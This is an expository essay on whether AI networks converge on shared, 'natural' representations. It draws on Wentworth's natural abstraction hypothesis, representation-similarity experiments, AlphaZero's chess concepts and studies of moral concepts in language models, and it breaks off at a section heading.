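Most of the large networks that researchers have compared were trained on people's photographs or writing. These networks might agree because they found the same patterns in the world, or because people chose and described their training data. An alien would live in our universe but would never have seen our photographs or writing, so only the first kind of agreement tells us much about aliens.

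### What each explanation predicts

Suppose two networks represent wolves and huskies as similar. One possible reason is that the animals really are similar. They share recent ancestors, so they have much the same shape and behaviour, and a network that groups them can use what it learns about one to predict the other. If this is why networks agree, they should agree more as their predictions improve, and they should agree even when they learn from very different data, such as recordings from heat-sensitive cameras in a forest that nobody visits.

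*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) summarises two reasons why more capable networks might develop similar representations. Few representations are good for many tasks, so a network that does more tasks has fewer options. Larger networks can also adopt a wider range of representations, so two of them are more likely to share a good one.

Training also tends to favour simple solutions. There are many complicated ways to fit a set of photographs and far fewer simple ones, so two networks could agree merely because both found a simple one, even if it isn't the one we care about. For example, if most of the huskies stand in snow and most of the wolves don't, both networks might tell them apart by the background. If this explanation is right, networks should agree about any simple pattern in their data, even an unimportant one, and agree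 less when training doesn't favour simplicity.

Networks might also agree because people design them similarly. Most large networks today are transformers. If shared design explains the agreement, networks of the same design should have similar representations even before training, and networks of different designs should still have different representations after training.

Finally, networks may agree because people selected and described their training data. People photograph huskies much more often than moss, and they write about wolves and dogs in the same books. If this explains the agreement, networks should agree most when their data comes from the same human sources, and less when nobody has selected or described the data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) cites experiments in which overlap between networks' training data and tasks made their representations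 more similar.

All of these explanations could be partly true. A preference for simple solutions, for example, would be little help in a world without simple patterns.

### Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis

The best-developed argument that the world's structure explains the agreement comes from John Wentworth, a researcher who studies how to make AI systems do what people want. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, he proposed that the world contains natural abstractions, which are summaries of parts of the world that many different kinds of mind would find useful for prediction, and that these are mostly the ones humans already use. They consist of the information about a thing that still matters at a distance. A water bottle contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs only six numbers to describe its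 position and orientation.

Wentworth supports the hypothesis with the way babies learn words. There are 1,024 possible pictures made of ten black or white squares, and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to divide those pictures into apples and everything else. Real images allow vastly more. Yet a baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples, so it must already favour some groupings over others. Wentworth thinks natural abstractions would explain this. But the baby also has the same kind of eyes and brain as the adult teaching it, which could explain it just as well.

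Wentworth's other main example, in *The Plan* (2025), doesn't depend on similar minds. In a box of gas, each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving. Suppose we know a molecule's velocity to one part in a million, and each collision doubles the error. After 20 collisions, the error is as large as the velocity. In ordinary air, this takes a few billionths of a second. Soon only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box help anyone predict the gas, because collisions don't change these. Even someone who cared about only one molecule could do no better, since its position would be as unpredictable as the others'. Wentworth concludes that humans, aliens and superintelligent machines would all need the same three quantities.

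### Two thousand flips of a coin

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) express this idea mathematically in *Natural Latents*. A latent is a quantity that a mind infers rather than observes directly. They call a latent natural if it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

Suppose we have a coin that may be biased, and we start with no idea how often it lands heads. We flip it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. If the first batch has 700 heads, we should expect about 700 in the second, so each batch tells us something about the other. But if we already know that the chance of heads is exactly 0.7, the first batch is no further help in predicting the second. The chance of heads therefore mediates between the batches:

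*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

Here *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the two batches, Λ is the latent, and the vertical bar means "given".

A latent is redundant if we can work it out from either part alone. We can estimate from a batch with 700 heads that the chance of heads is between about 0.67 and 0.73, and the other batch will usually give nearly the same estimate. The chance of heads is therefore also approximately redundant, which makes it an approximate natural latent.

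Other quantities meet only one of the conditions. We can almost always work out from either batch which side of the coin comes up more often, so that fact is redundant. But it doesn't mediate, because even if we know that heads is more common, learning that the first batch had 700 heads rather than 520 still helps us predict the second. A complete list of the first 1,000 flips does mediate, since once we have it, we can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. But it isn't redundant, because nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch.

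Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that mediates must determine any latent that is redundant. If we can read something off either batch, the batches share that information, and the mediator accounts for everything they share. In the example, the chance of heads should therefore determine which side leads in the first batch, and it does unless the coin is almost fair. Wentworth and Lorell measure the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single fair flip. If we know the second batch, the uncertainty about which side led in the first is 0.058 bits on average. The theorem guarantees that if we know the chance of heads instead, the average uncertainty is at most about twice as large, or 0.12 bits.

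### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose two minds, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the two batches, and each has a latent that accounts for everything the batches have in common. If Alice's latent is natural, it can always be calculated from Bob's. Bob might think in odds of 7 to 3, or track the coin's bias together with the day's weather, but Alice's 0.7 can be calculated from either.

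Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob might remember every flip in the first batch, or every flip in the second, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her latent is redundant, meaning it can be calculated from either batch alone. If Bob's latent is natural too, they can translate in both directions.

The theorem makes some progress on Quine's problem, in which two speakers react identically but might mean different things. It doesn't help with Goodman's problem, because it assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. A mind that thinks in terms of green expects the next emerald to be green, while one that thinks in terms of grue expects it to be blue. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts.

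Another limitation is that many things have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two parts obey a rule that never fails and are otherwise independent. The heights of parents and their children are related, for example, but we can't tell from one person's height alone how much of it they share with the other. The theorem doesn't show how often useful natural latents exist.

Even if a system's internal states can be translated into our concepts, we may never work out how to do it. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth points out that a system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and still behave perfectly. Wentworth expects real systems to be less scrambled than this, partly because training favours methods that still work when the data changes a little.

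Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect that minds will use natural latents, though they don't prove it. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for what two parts have in common, and a mind with limited capacity needs small summaries. *The Plan* adds that the theory doesn't yet explain what form a mind should store its summaries in, or how to find the laws that connect them, such as the law relating a gas's pressure to its volume.

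Cifuentes studies a similar question about whole models of the world, treating each model as a machine that moves between hidden states. Some machines with the same behaviour can be reduced to one simplest version. For example, a machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 for as long as we press "continue" needs only two states, and we can reduce a four-state version to this one by merging states in pairs. If all machines with the same behaviour could be reduced this way, minds with the same predictions would have a common core. But Cifuentes proves that some machines with identical behaviour remain structurally far apart even if we tolerate small errors.

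The result is better for two restricted kinds of machine. In one kind, the current state, the action taken and the output together determine the next state. Machines of this kind have a single simplest version, and under fairly mild conditions, two that behave almost alike have simplest versions that are almost alike. So whether networks must agree depends partly on which kind of machine they resemble. Experiments have found some signs of this kind of structure in transformers.

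### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on an online forum, argues that when two systems share abstractions, they do so almost entirely because the systems are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera won't develop the concept of blue, however long it watches the same scene as a system with a colour camera. Limited memory matters too, since a mind that could store every detail separately would not need to summarise.

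The essay's best example shows how different goals can lead to different concepts, even with the same world, senses and memory. Two players each have a six-by-six grid and can turn any square black or white. One scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. The other scores for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. If neither has enough memory to treat each square separately, the first will probably group the squares into halves and the second into edge and middle.

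In a comment on the essay, a defender of the hypothesis replied that the hypothesis is about systems with broad abilities. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, but we came to use both concepts as our abilities grew. A narrow system may need only a few natural abstractions, and its senses and goals will affect which ones. A more capable system will pick up others whenever they become useful, because alternatives such as simulating every particle take far too much computation. The defender also accepts that the hypothesis would be false if capable systems with different goals didn't converge.

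This is convincing about infrared, which affects anything that gets warm. But it makes the hypothesis more about what a capable mind could learn than about what it already uses. Either player could learn the other's grouping to predict the other's moves, but would have no use for it if alone. Many social concepts may be like this. A capable alien would probably learn what we find polite if it had to predict humans, but it would have no reason to if it never met us.

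### Physics as a patchwork

Another objection is that there may be no single best description of the world for networks to converge on. Physics uses many theories, each of which works best at a certain scale. For example, sunlight makes a net of bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool. If we treat light as rays, we can calculate where the lines will be, but they come out infinitely bright. If we treat light as waves, the brightness is finite and the lines have fine fringes. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that we need both theories to explain such patterns, because their overall shape comes from the rays and their details from the waves. A mind that had mastered one theory might not arrive at the other just by learning more.

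Even the gas is a complicated example. Physicists define its entropy by counting the arrangements of molecules that would look the same to us, so they have to choose how finely to distinguish arrangements, and the gas itself doesn't determine that choice. Temperature also has no single basis in small-scale physics. In a simple gas it reflects how fast the molecules move, but the light in a hot oven also has a temperature, even though it contains no molecules.

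These points are less damaging than they seem. If we distinguish the arrangements in a fixed amount of gas twice as finely, its entropy rises by the same amount whether the gas is hot or cold, so our predictions about the gas don't change. The gas and the light in an oven settle at the same temperature even though they are made of different things, so anyone who uses ovens has a good reason to have the concept of temperature. The patchwork makes it likely that an abstraction is natural at a particular scale. Temperature would surely be useful to a creature that builds telescopes, but it might be useless to one the size of a molecule.

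The same criticism is more persuasive about the data. Ordinary cameras record the narrow band of light that humans can see, and people photograph what interests them. People also write mostly about one another and about things roughly their own size. More photographs and text give a network more of this human-scale world, not a neutral sample of everything. So today's networks may be converging on the world as people have recorded it, and networks trained on very different data might converge on something else.

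### Untrained networks can be more alike

Before testing other data, we need to know how similar untrained networks are. Usama and Chang gave 14 language models from several families 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They compared the models' representations, then did the same for untrained versions with random weights.

The untrained versions were more alike than the trained models. With CKA, which compares the similarities between all pairs of questions, the average was 0.864 for the untrained versions and 0.612 for the trained models. With the neighbour score, using five neighbours, the averages were 0.592 and 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the transformer design, and that training makes models less alike.

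Long representations and few items can inflate CKA scores. By Gröger and colleagues' formula, two networks producing pure noise, with 3,000 numbers for each of 800 questions, would score about 0.79. Real representations are much less random, but the study did not subtract the chance score. The trained models also averaged between 0.83 and 0.90 in other parts of the same study, so the size of the gap is unclear. The neighbour scores are better evidence because their chance level here is less than 0.01.

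Random networks agree with one another because they all receive the same questions. An untrained language model turns each word into an arbitrary list of numbers and mixes the lists together. Within each such network, two questions that share many words tend to produce similar results, so the networks agree about which questions are alike. This agreement reflects the wording of the questions, since untrained networks contain no information about what the words refer to.

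This makes similarity between two language models much less impressive, unless it exceeds the similarity between their untrained versions. The objection is weaker for agreement between language models and vision networks. An untrained vision network can group pictures only by something like colour and shape, and an untrained language model can group captions only by their words, so their groupings should have little in common. Most of the agreement must therefore come from training, although that training used human photographs and captions.

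Usama and Chang also found that the trained models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). The neighbour score showed the same pattern. They suggest that when a question is too hard, a model spreads its attention evenly over the words instead of focusing on the important ones, and that models that do this look similar. If so, some of the agreement between networks comes from failing in the same way.

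Mathematics was an exception. The models scored 0.89 on the easier problems and 0.76 on the harder ones. Usama and Chang think this is because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to use similar methods. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and haven't tested it separately. But it fits what other researchers found in small networks that do clock arithmetic, and what Minsky would have expected.

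The models also became less alike on the way to an answer. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict whether the answer would be correct. The average similarity score was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Two models may therefore process a question in much the same way at first and then arrive at an answer quite differently.

### Simulated ropes and real galaxies

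To reduce the influence of human descriptions, researchers can train networks to predict what happens next in a simulation. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used five simulated environments, including a maze, a rope and a heap of granules. In each one, a network received the recent frames and actions and predicted the next frame. These predictors all had the same design, but they received the frames through different vision networks, which were already trained and kept fixed. Four kinds of vision network had been trained in different ways. For example, one had learned by matching pictures with text, and another by filling in missing parts of pictures.

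Li and colleagues used one high-performing predictor as a reference and measured how many neighbours the others shared with it. Over ten passes through the training data, predictors with these two kinds of eye generally grew more similar to the reference. At the start of training, the predictors usually agreed less than their eyes did, and the agreement recovered as they learned to predict, so it didn't just come from their eyes. Li and colleagues could also swap layers between some pairs of predictors by adding a small adapter, and the combined network could still plan actions reasonably well.

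Predictors whose vision component was a ResNet, an older non-transformer design, stayed far from the reference in every environment. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that design limits convergence. But the ResNet predictors succeeded in only 26 per cent of attempts to push a block into place, compared with 90 per cent for the reference, so they may not have learned enough about the simulation to agree with the others.

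The predictors received no human descriptions of the ropes or granules, so learning how things move does seem to make networks more alike. But the vision models they relied on had all learned from pictures that people collected, and some had learned from captions too, so some of the similarity may still come from human data.

Experiments with galaxies have the same weakness. In 2025, Kshitij Duraphe and colleagues compared how different networks represented images of galaxies from several telescopes and measurements of the galaxies' spectra. Larger networks generally overlapped more in which galaxies they represented as similar. Humans didn't arrange the galaxies, which are far outside the human scale. But many of the networks had first been trained on everyday photographs, and people had designed the telescopes and chosen where to point them. The agreement might also concern something as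 simple as a galaxy's brightness or distance, which is a fact about the sky but wouldn't take much intelligence to find.

### Recordings of the brain

In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) tested 14 networks trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The networks came from five families that differed in design, training data and training task. The researchers gave them recordings of six people watching three hours of *The Big Bang Theory*.

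Brain activity changes gradually, so any two networks might represent nearby moments as similar. To measure how much agreement this alone would produce, the team shifted one network's results in time relative to the other's, which kept the gradual changes but broke the match between the recordings. All 78 pairs of networks from different families shared more neighbours than this baseline, and 75 also scored above it on CKA.

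The team then tested how well they could use each network's representations to recover standard features of the recordings, such as the strength of different brain rhythms. Within each family, networks that did better on this test tended to agree more with networks from other families. Size predicted agreement poorly, perhaps because larger EEG networks aren't reliably better.

This is good evidence that networks can agree without learning from words or photographs. The data still comes from humans, since it consists of brain activity recorded by electrodes, but no person decided which moments were alike, so the networks didn't get their groupings from human labels. The agreement may still concern fairly basic features of the signal. Networks that recovered these features better became more similar to language models on CKA, but not consistently on the neighbour score. The study also used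 only six viewers and one television series.

### Molecules without descriptions

Models of matter provide a stronger test, because they learn about things that have no human meaning. In 2025, Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly 60 scientific models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some received a molecule as a string of letters, some as a diagram of atoms and bonds, and others as the positions of its atoms in space. Models that had learned from different datasets still represented small molecules in very similar ways. Among models that predict the forces between atoms, the better ones were more alike.

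The models differed more in design and input than the language models that Usama and Chang compared. Many had learned from energies and forces rather than from human descriptions of molecules, so it is hard to see how human language could have produced the agreement. But people chose which substances to include and often used the same approximate methods to calculate the energies. Models that learn from those calculations could agree partly because they learn the same errors.

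Edamadaka and colleagues also found that when they tested structures very different from any in the training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. Like the language models that failed the same questions, these models were alike because they had learned too little to differ. Agreement is therefore better evidence of a shared discovery when the networks also make good predictions.

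### What AlphaZero learned about chess

AlphaZero, which taught itself chess from the rules alone, is the clearest case of a powerful system developing human concepts without human examples. Thomas McGrath and colleagues probed it at successive stages of training for concepts such as whether a king is safe or whether one player has more valuable pieces. Many of these concepts became easier to detect in its representations as it improved.

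They also looked at how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. Beginners learn that a queen is worth about nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three. AlphaZero's values were nothing like these early in training, but moved towards them as it learned. Nobody had told it what the pieces were worth, so this is independent convergence. AlphaZero also learned its values differently from us, by playing millions of games and doing far more calculation than any human could.

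AlphaZero also differed from humans in how its openings developed. In the earliest recorded human games, players nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn, and they later took up a wider range of openings. AlphaZero began by trying all the first moves about equally and gradually narrowed them down. Separate training runs could also produce different preferred replies to a well-known opening, even with the same rules and program. So players facing the same problem can arrive at the same piece values and still differ in style.

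Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that humans might not have. They looked for patterns in its representations that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept only the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between strong humans.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in chess positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. With so few players, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from practice, but the result suggests that AlphaZero had some concepts that the best human players lacked and could learn.

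This experiment removes more of the human influence that comes through examples and descriptions than any of the others. But people invented chess, and AlphaZero received the board with its squares and piece types already separated, so it never had to discover that there were pieces. The values it gave them are good evidence that very different minds can arrive at the same concepts when they face the same problem, but we could expect an alien to value a queen above a rook only if it played chess.

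## Do language models learn human moral concepts?

Language models handle words like "cruelty" and "fairness" well, but they learned them from human writing, so they can't show whether another mind would reach these concepts independently. Nobody has run an experiment on moral concepts comparable to AlphaZero, which learned what a queen is worth from the rules of chess alone. Language models are still relevant to an older dispute about whether anyone can learn a moral concept without sharing the feelings behind it.

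### Could an outsider learn to use "cruel"?

Philosophers call cruelty a thick concept because it both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls an act cruel reports roughly that it caused suffering, on purpose or through indifference, and also condemns it. "Wrong" is thin by comparison, since someone who calls an act wrong condemns it but says almost nothing about what happened.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought we could separate the descriptive part of a word like "cruel" from the disapproval it expresses. On this view, an outsider who felt no disapproval could learn the descriptive part and would then apply the word to the same acts as everyone else.

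In his 1981 essay "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following", John McDowell doubted that an outsider could learn a moral concept without trying to understand the concern behind it. He suspected that the acts a moral word covers may have nothing in common that we could describe without mentioning that concern. A dentist can cause pain without being cruel, for example, while a guest who pretends not to see a lonely child may be cruel. If so, an outsider could memorise a list of cruel acts but wouldn't know which other acts belong on it. McDowell didn't require the outsider to share the concern, only to try to see its point, as an anthropologist might.

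Simon Blackburn replied that an untidy collection of acts would prove little about morality, since the things people find funny also have little in common apart from making people laugh. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected more directly in 2000. They argued that people learn a word like "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then agree about most new ones. If the examples had nothing in common, this agreement would be a miracle, so there must be a pattern, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state. A defender of McDowell can answer that people agree about new cases because they react to them in similar ways, just as creatures with similar eyes might agree about what is green.

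### What would a language model's success show?

A language model seems to be the kind of outsider this argument requires. As far as anyone knows, it has never been hurt and feels nothing when it processes a description of torture. If it can still apply "cruel" to new cases as well as people do, Hare seems to have been right.

But a language model is an outsider that has had a lot of help from people who share the concern. Freudenthal's alien would hear "bad" after certain answers to sums, much like a learner given neutral descriptions of a thousand acts, each labeled "cruel" or "not cruel". A language model also gets novels, court judgments, apologies and long arguments about whether a joke went too far, in which people describe what they noticed and why it mattered to them.

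A model's success would show that human writing contains enough information to learn how people use "cruel". It would refute anyone who thought that only a creature with the right feelings could use the word correctly. It wouldn't refute McDowell or Blackburn. McDowell could say that a system trained on so many explanations has done something like seeing the point of the concept, while Blackburn could say that it has learned to predict a human reaction. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because the model might be too small or people might disagree about the cases it got wrong.

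A better test would remove every moral word and every expression of approval or outrage from the training text, train a model on what remains, and then teach it the word "cruel" from a few hundred labelled descriptions. If the model agreed with people about new cases, cruel acts would have a pattern that a learner could find without being told that people care about suffering. The text could still reflect that concern, though, because people who care about suffering chose what to write down.

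Success can also mean different things. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish predicting people's moral judgements from applying a moral principle. They write the prediction task as estimating

*P*(*j* | *q*, π)

which is the probability that a member of the population π gives the judgement *j* when asked the question *q*. To apply a principle, a system has to pick out the morally relevant features of a case and derive a judgement from them. A model could do either without the other. It might know that 80 per cent of people would call a prank cruel but have no idea which detail made it so. It might also reason flawlessly from a theory that most people reject. Kierans and colleagues add that recognising harm doesn't settle what to do about it. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, while a follower of Kant refuses to use one person merely as a means, however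 much harm that would prevent.

### Looking for moral categories

Most researchers who look for moral concepts inside language models take their categories from moral foundations theory. This psychological theory traces moral judgements to a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Liberty was added later.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the first five concerns in 14 models from four families. They paired each base model, trained only to predict text, with a version trained further to follow instructions. They collected more than 200 one-sentence scenarios for each concern, and as many about acts that merely break social conventions. They then recorded the models' representations of the scenarios and subtracted the average for one category from the average for another. The result is a direction,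 a pattern of changes to the numbers in a representation that leads from, say, breaches of convention towards failures of care.

They then tried these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In every base model, posts about a concern tended to lie further along its direction than posts without moral content, but the tendency was modest. If we pick one post about authority and one non-moral post at random, the direction typically ranks them correctly about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. For loyalty, the figure is 56 per cent. Yu and colleagues also used whichever layer separated the posts best, which somewhat inflates the results.

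The base models already had these directions, so they must have learned them from predicting text. Further training only adjusted them. For example, it made the direction for care more distinct in one Llama model and made the directions for all five concerns less distinct in one Qwen model.

The team also tested whether the models used these directions. While a model answered a standard questionnaire about moral concerns, they changed its representations by adding or subtracting some of the direction for one concern, such as "care". In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted. This is much better evidence than the Reddit posts because it shows that the directions affect a model's output, at least when it fills in a questionnaire.

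To see what the concerns consisted of, the team used a second network to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few simpler patterns. In one Llama model, care split into separate patterns for physical suffering and emotional distress. One of the patterns for sanctity in the base version responded to passages about the religious education of Christian children, so an alien would be unlikely to have it.

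### One moral ingredient or several?

A model could pass such tests with only a general detector of moral subjects. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested for this by comparing the directions with one another in three models from the OLMo family.

The study used 240 pairs of sentences, 40 for each of the six concerns. One sentence in each pair had moral content, and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. A separate probe for each concern learned to distinguish the moral sentences from the neutral ones. The probes classified nearly all the test sentences correctly, but each was tested on only 16, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80 per cent.

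Each probe defines a direction, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. The cosines would be 1 (identical directions) if the model had a single detector for everything moral, and 0 (right angles) if the six categories were unrelated. In the smallest model, the average cosine was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, so the categories were distinct but had something in common.

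Any six probes that separate loaded sentences from bland ones might be somewhat similar, so Reblitz-Richardson repeated the procedure with six non-moral properties, such as tense and grammaticality. The average cosine between these probes was 0.013, almost exactly a right angle. The matched pairs were essential, because when all six non-moral probes used the same set of neutral sentences, the average rose to 0.53. The probes were all learning to recognise that set.

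The probes separated moral sentences from neutral ones, not good acts from bad ones, so the shared ingredient may only mark the subject as moral. It may not be the evaluation that, on Hare's view, every thick concept combines with a description. It may even reflect emotion instead, since moral sentences tend to be emotional and Reblitz-Richardson didn't test whether six emotional but non-moral categories would have as much in common.

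The study followed the smallest model through its early training. At the start, the probes were no more accurate than chance and their directions were almost at right angles. After 5,000 steps, the probes were 97 per cent accurate and the average cosine between their directions had risen to 0.34. By step 36,000 it had fallen to 0.29. The model seems to have learned a rough sense of moral subject matter first and then slowly separated the categories.

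Reblitz-Richardson also used dilemmas that set two concerns against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. The directions for care and authority should help explain the direction for such a dilemma. On average, a dilemma's own two concerns accounted for about 12 per cent of its direction, compared with 4 per cent for two unrelated concerns. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the remainder represents moral tension. Some of it probably reflects style, since the dilemmas read like little stories, unlike the other sentences.

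### Do models divide morality as people do?

Moral foundations theory divides the concerns into two kinds: care and fairness, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind groups together. Neither study found this division, but their findings differ on how the concerns are related.

Yu and colleagues found that loyalty and authority were almost the same in all 14 of their models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity was far from the other four concerns, also in 12. Reblitz-Richardson found that sanctity most often paired with care, perhaps because both are about protecting something vulnerable.

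The two studies differ mainly on sanctity. At a middle layer of the smallest OLMo model, loyalty and authority were the closest pair, and fairness was slightly closer to authority than to care, as in the other study. The teams also used different models, sentences and measures of closeness, and neither tried its method on the other's models. Reblitz-Richardson had little chance of confirming the two groups anyway, because there are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in ten.

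It is hard to say whether either arrangement is nonhuman. Yu and colleagues point out that the concerns group differently across societies, and that the two-group pattern may be typical mainly of Western ones. They suggest that loyalty, authority and fairness lie close together partly because developers reward models for being compliant. Those rewards can't fully explain the pattern, because the base models show it too.

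Another result casts more doubt on whether these are the models' own concepts. Reblitz-Richardson used a program to sort a model's representations of the moral sentences into groups, without giving it the six concerns. The best match between its groups and the concerns scored 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The questionnaire experiment is a reason to think that models use something like these categories, but the categories don't seem to be the main way a model sorts moral situations.

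Language models also wrote most of the scenarios in both studies. People checked the scenarios in one study, while the other used largely automatic filters. Some of what the probes found may therefore reflect how language models typically depict an act of loyalty.

### Marking down a sentence for its morals

A mind that shares our moral concepts should also distinguish moral goodness from other kinds of goodness. Someone can be good at burglary without being a good person, and a grammatical sentence can express an immoral idea. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models distinguish between different kinds of goodness.

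Researchers wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and made four versions of each with progressively more grammatical mistakes. One group of people rated the sentences for morality and another rated them for grammar. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

Many models mixed up moral goodness and grammaticality. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small model, the correlation between the two was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave a grammar score of 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages. It gave −3.77 to an equally grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop.

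Another set of sentences included an object of known price in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. The same model's estimates of the object's value correlated 0.73 with how moral the act described was, but only about 0.3 with the real price. The team didn't ask people to estimate the prices, so we can't tell whether people would make a milder version of this mistake.

The models' moral ratings closely matched people's, with correlations above 0.9, and neither bad grammar nor an expensive watch changed those ratings much. By this test, the models had learned which acts people consider good. They had more trouble with the concept of a grammatical sentence, because moral approval influenced their judgments of grammar.

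Cho and colleagues found a direction for morality inside the models and reversed the representations along it while the models rated other things. At the best layer, this raised the correlation between Qwen's estimates and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55, so the moral information had been interfering with the estimates. Base models showed the same overlap. The team suspects it comes from the many uses of words like "good" in ordinary text, though they didn't test this. The largest commercial models mostly kept morality and grammar apart, so the confusion isn't inevitable for a system that learns from human writing.

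### The same dilemma in six languages

A model with a single concept of permissible behaviour should judge an act the same way whatever the language of the question, while a model that has learned each community's morality separately should match the judgements of the people who speak that language. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, found that the judgements of 13 models changed with the language but didn't match those of its speakers.

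Their most useful test used dilemmas that native speakers of six languages had judged themselves, which rules out bad translation as an explanation. The team scored how well the models' choices agreed with the majority of speakers, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The average was 0.75 in English, about 0.6 in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. So the models' judgements changed with the language, but they agreed less with native speakers' judgements in the other five languages than in English.

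The explanations varied less. The team studied one Qwen model's explanations in detail and used a second model to classify them. Reasoning about consequences was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duty was the most common. Farid and colleagues conclude that the models apply much the same moral ideas in every language and don't adapt them to local values.

A simpler explanation is that the models understand Hindi and Arabic less well. If so, they should also do worse on non-moral questions in those languages, so comparing scores on moral and equally difficult non-moral questions would help to separate the two explanations. Either way, these models most reliably apply the concepts of people who write in English.

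### A narrower range of reasons

Even in English, models resemble some people more than others. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They rewrote the stories to make models less likely to recognise them, and kept the full range of readers' verdicts, about 32 per dilemma. They then asked each of ten models to judge every dilemma as many times as people had.

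When nearly all the readers agreed, the models' verdicts usually matched theirs. But when readers were evenly split, the models tended to repeat one verdict, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. On these dilemmas, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the readers' by about 34 percentage points on average.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in all the explanations into 60 types. The ten values the models mentioned most made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions, while the ten that people mentioned most made up 35.2 per cent of theirs. The two lists were nearly the same, and autonomy came first on both, but it accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. People more often mentioned values such as inclusion, communication and the welfare of children.

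The models may still have had the missing concepts. When the team told them which values people tend to raise on a given topic, the models' verdicts came 64 per cent closer to people's. A model has to understand a value to some extent to use such a hint. The models seem to differ from people mostly in which values they consider by default. However, the models in this study are now old.

### The things people care about

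In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) argue that even if future models from different laboratories all came to represent "good" in the same way, we couldn't conclude that they had found something in the world. They accept that separately trained networks share a great deal of structure, but think that it reflects the world as humans experience it. The word for a dragon lies close to the words for serpent and monster in both English and Portuguese, although there are no dragons. Similarly, many philosophers deny that words such as "good" and "ought" describe anything, and even many who disagree think that goodness depends on more basic facts.

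Ramidi and Scharp offer no measurements of moral words to support this argument. They seem right that agreement between language models can't show whether there are moral facts, because models trained on the same people's writing would agree about "good" whether or not there were any. But they argue mainly against the idea that the shared structure is fundamental, and something, such as temperature, can be real without being fundamental.

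Wentworth, who proposed that the world contains natural abstractions, thinks the things people care about, such as trees, friends, dogs and pain, are probably among them. Wentworth once put the chance that both this claim and the general hypothesis are true at about 70 per cent, and later raised it to at least 85. Wentworth is less sure that human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so much between distant cultures.

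We can think of a person's values as a rule that ranks situations based on their descriptions. An alien naturalist on Earth would need the concept of a dog to predict what happens in a park, but it would need to know how much a dog's life matters compared with a child's only to predict the dog's owner. But a language model is trained largely to predict what people write, which depends on what they value, so its training strongly favors learning both the concepts and the values.

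Thick concepts such as cruelty make the distinction harder to apply. On Hare's view, anyone could learn to recognise cruel acts, whether or not they disapproved of them. McDowell thought nobody could pick out those acts without some grasp of why people mind them. If he was right, a mind that knew of all the things people care about but nothing of their values would have no concept of cruelty. It would have the concepts of pain, intention and helplessness, but might see no reason to combine them as we do.

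### Whose concept of cruelty?

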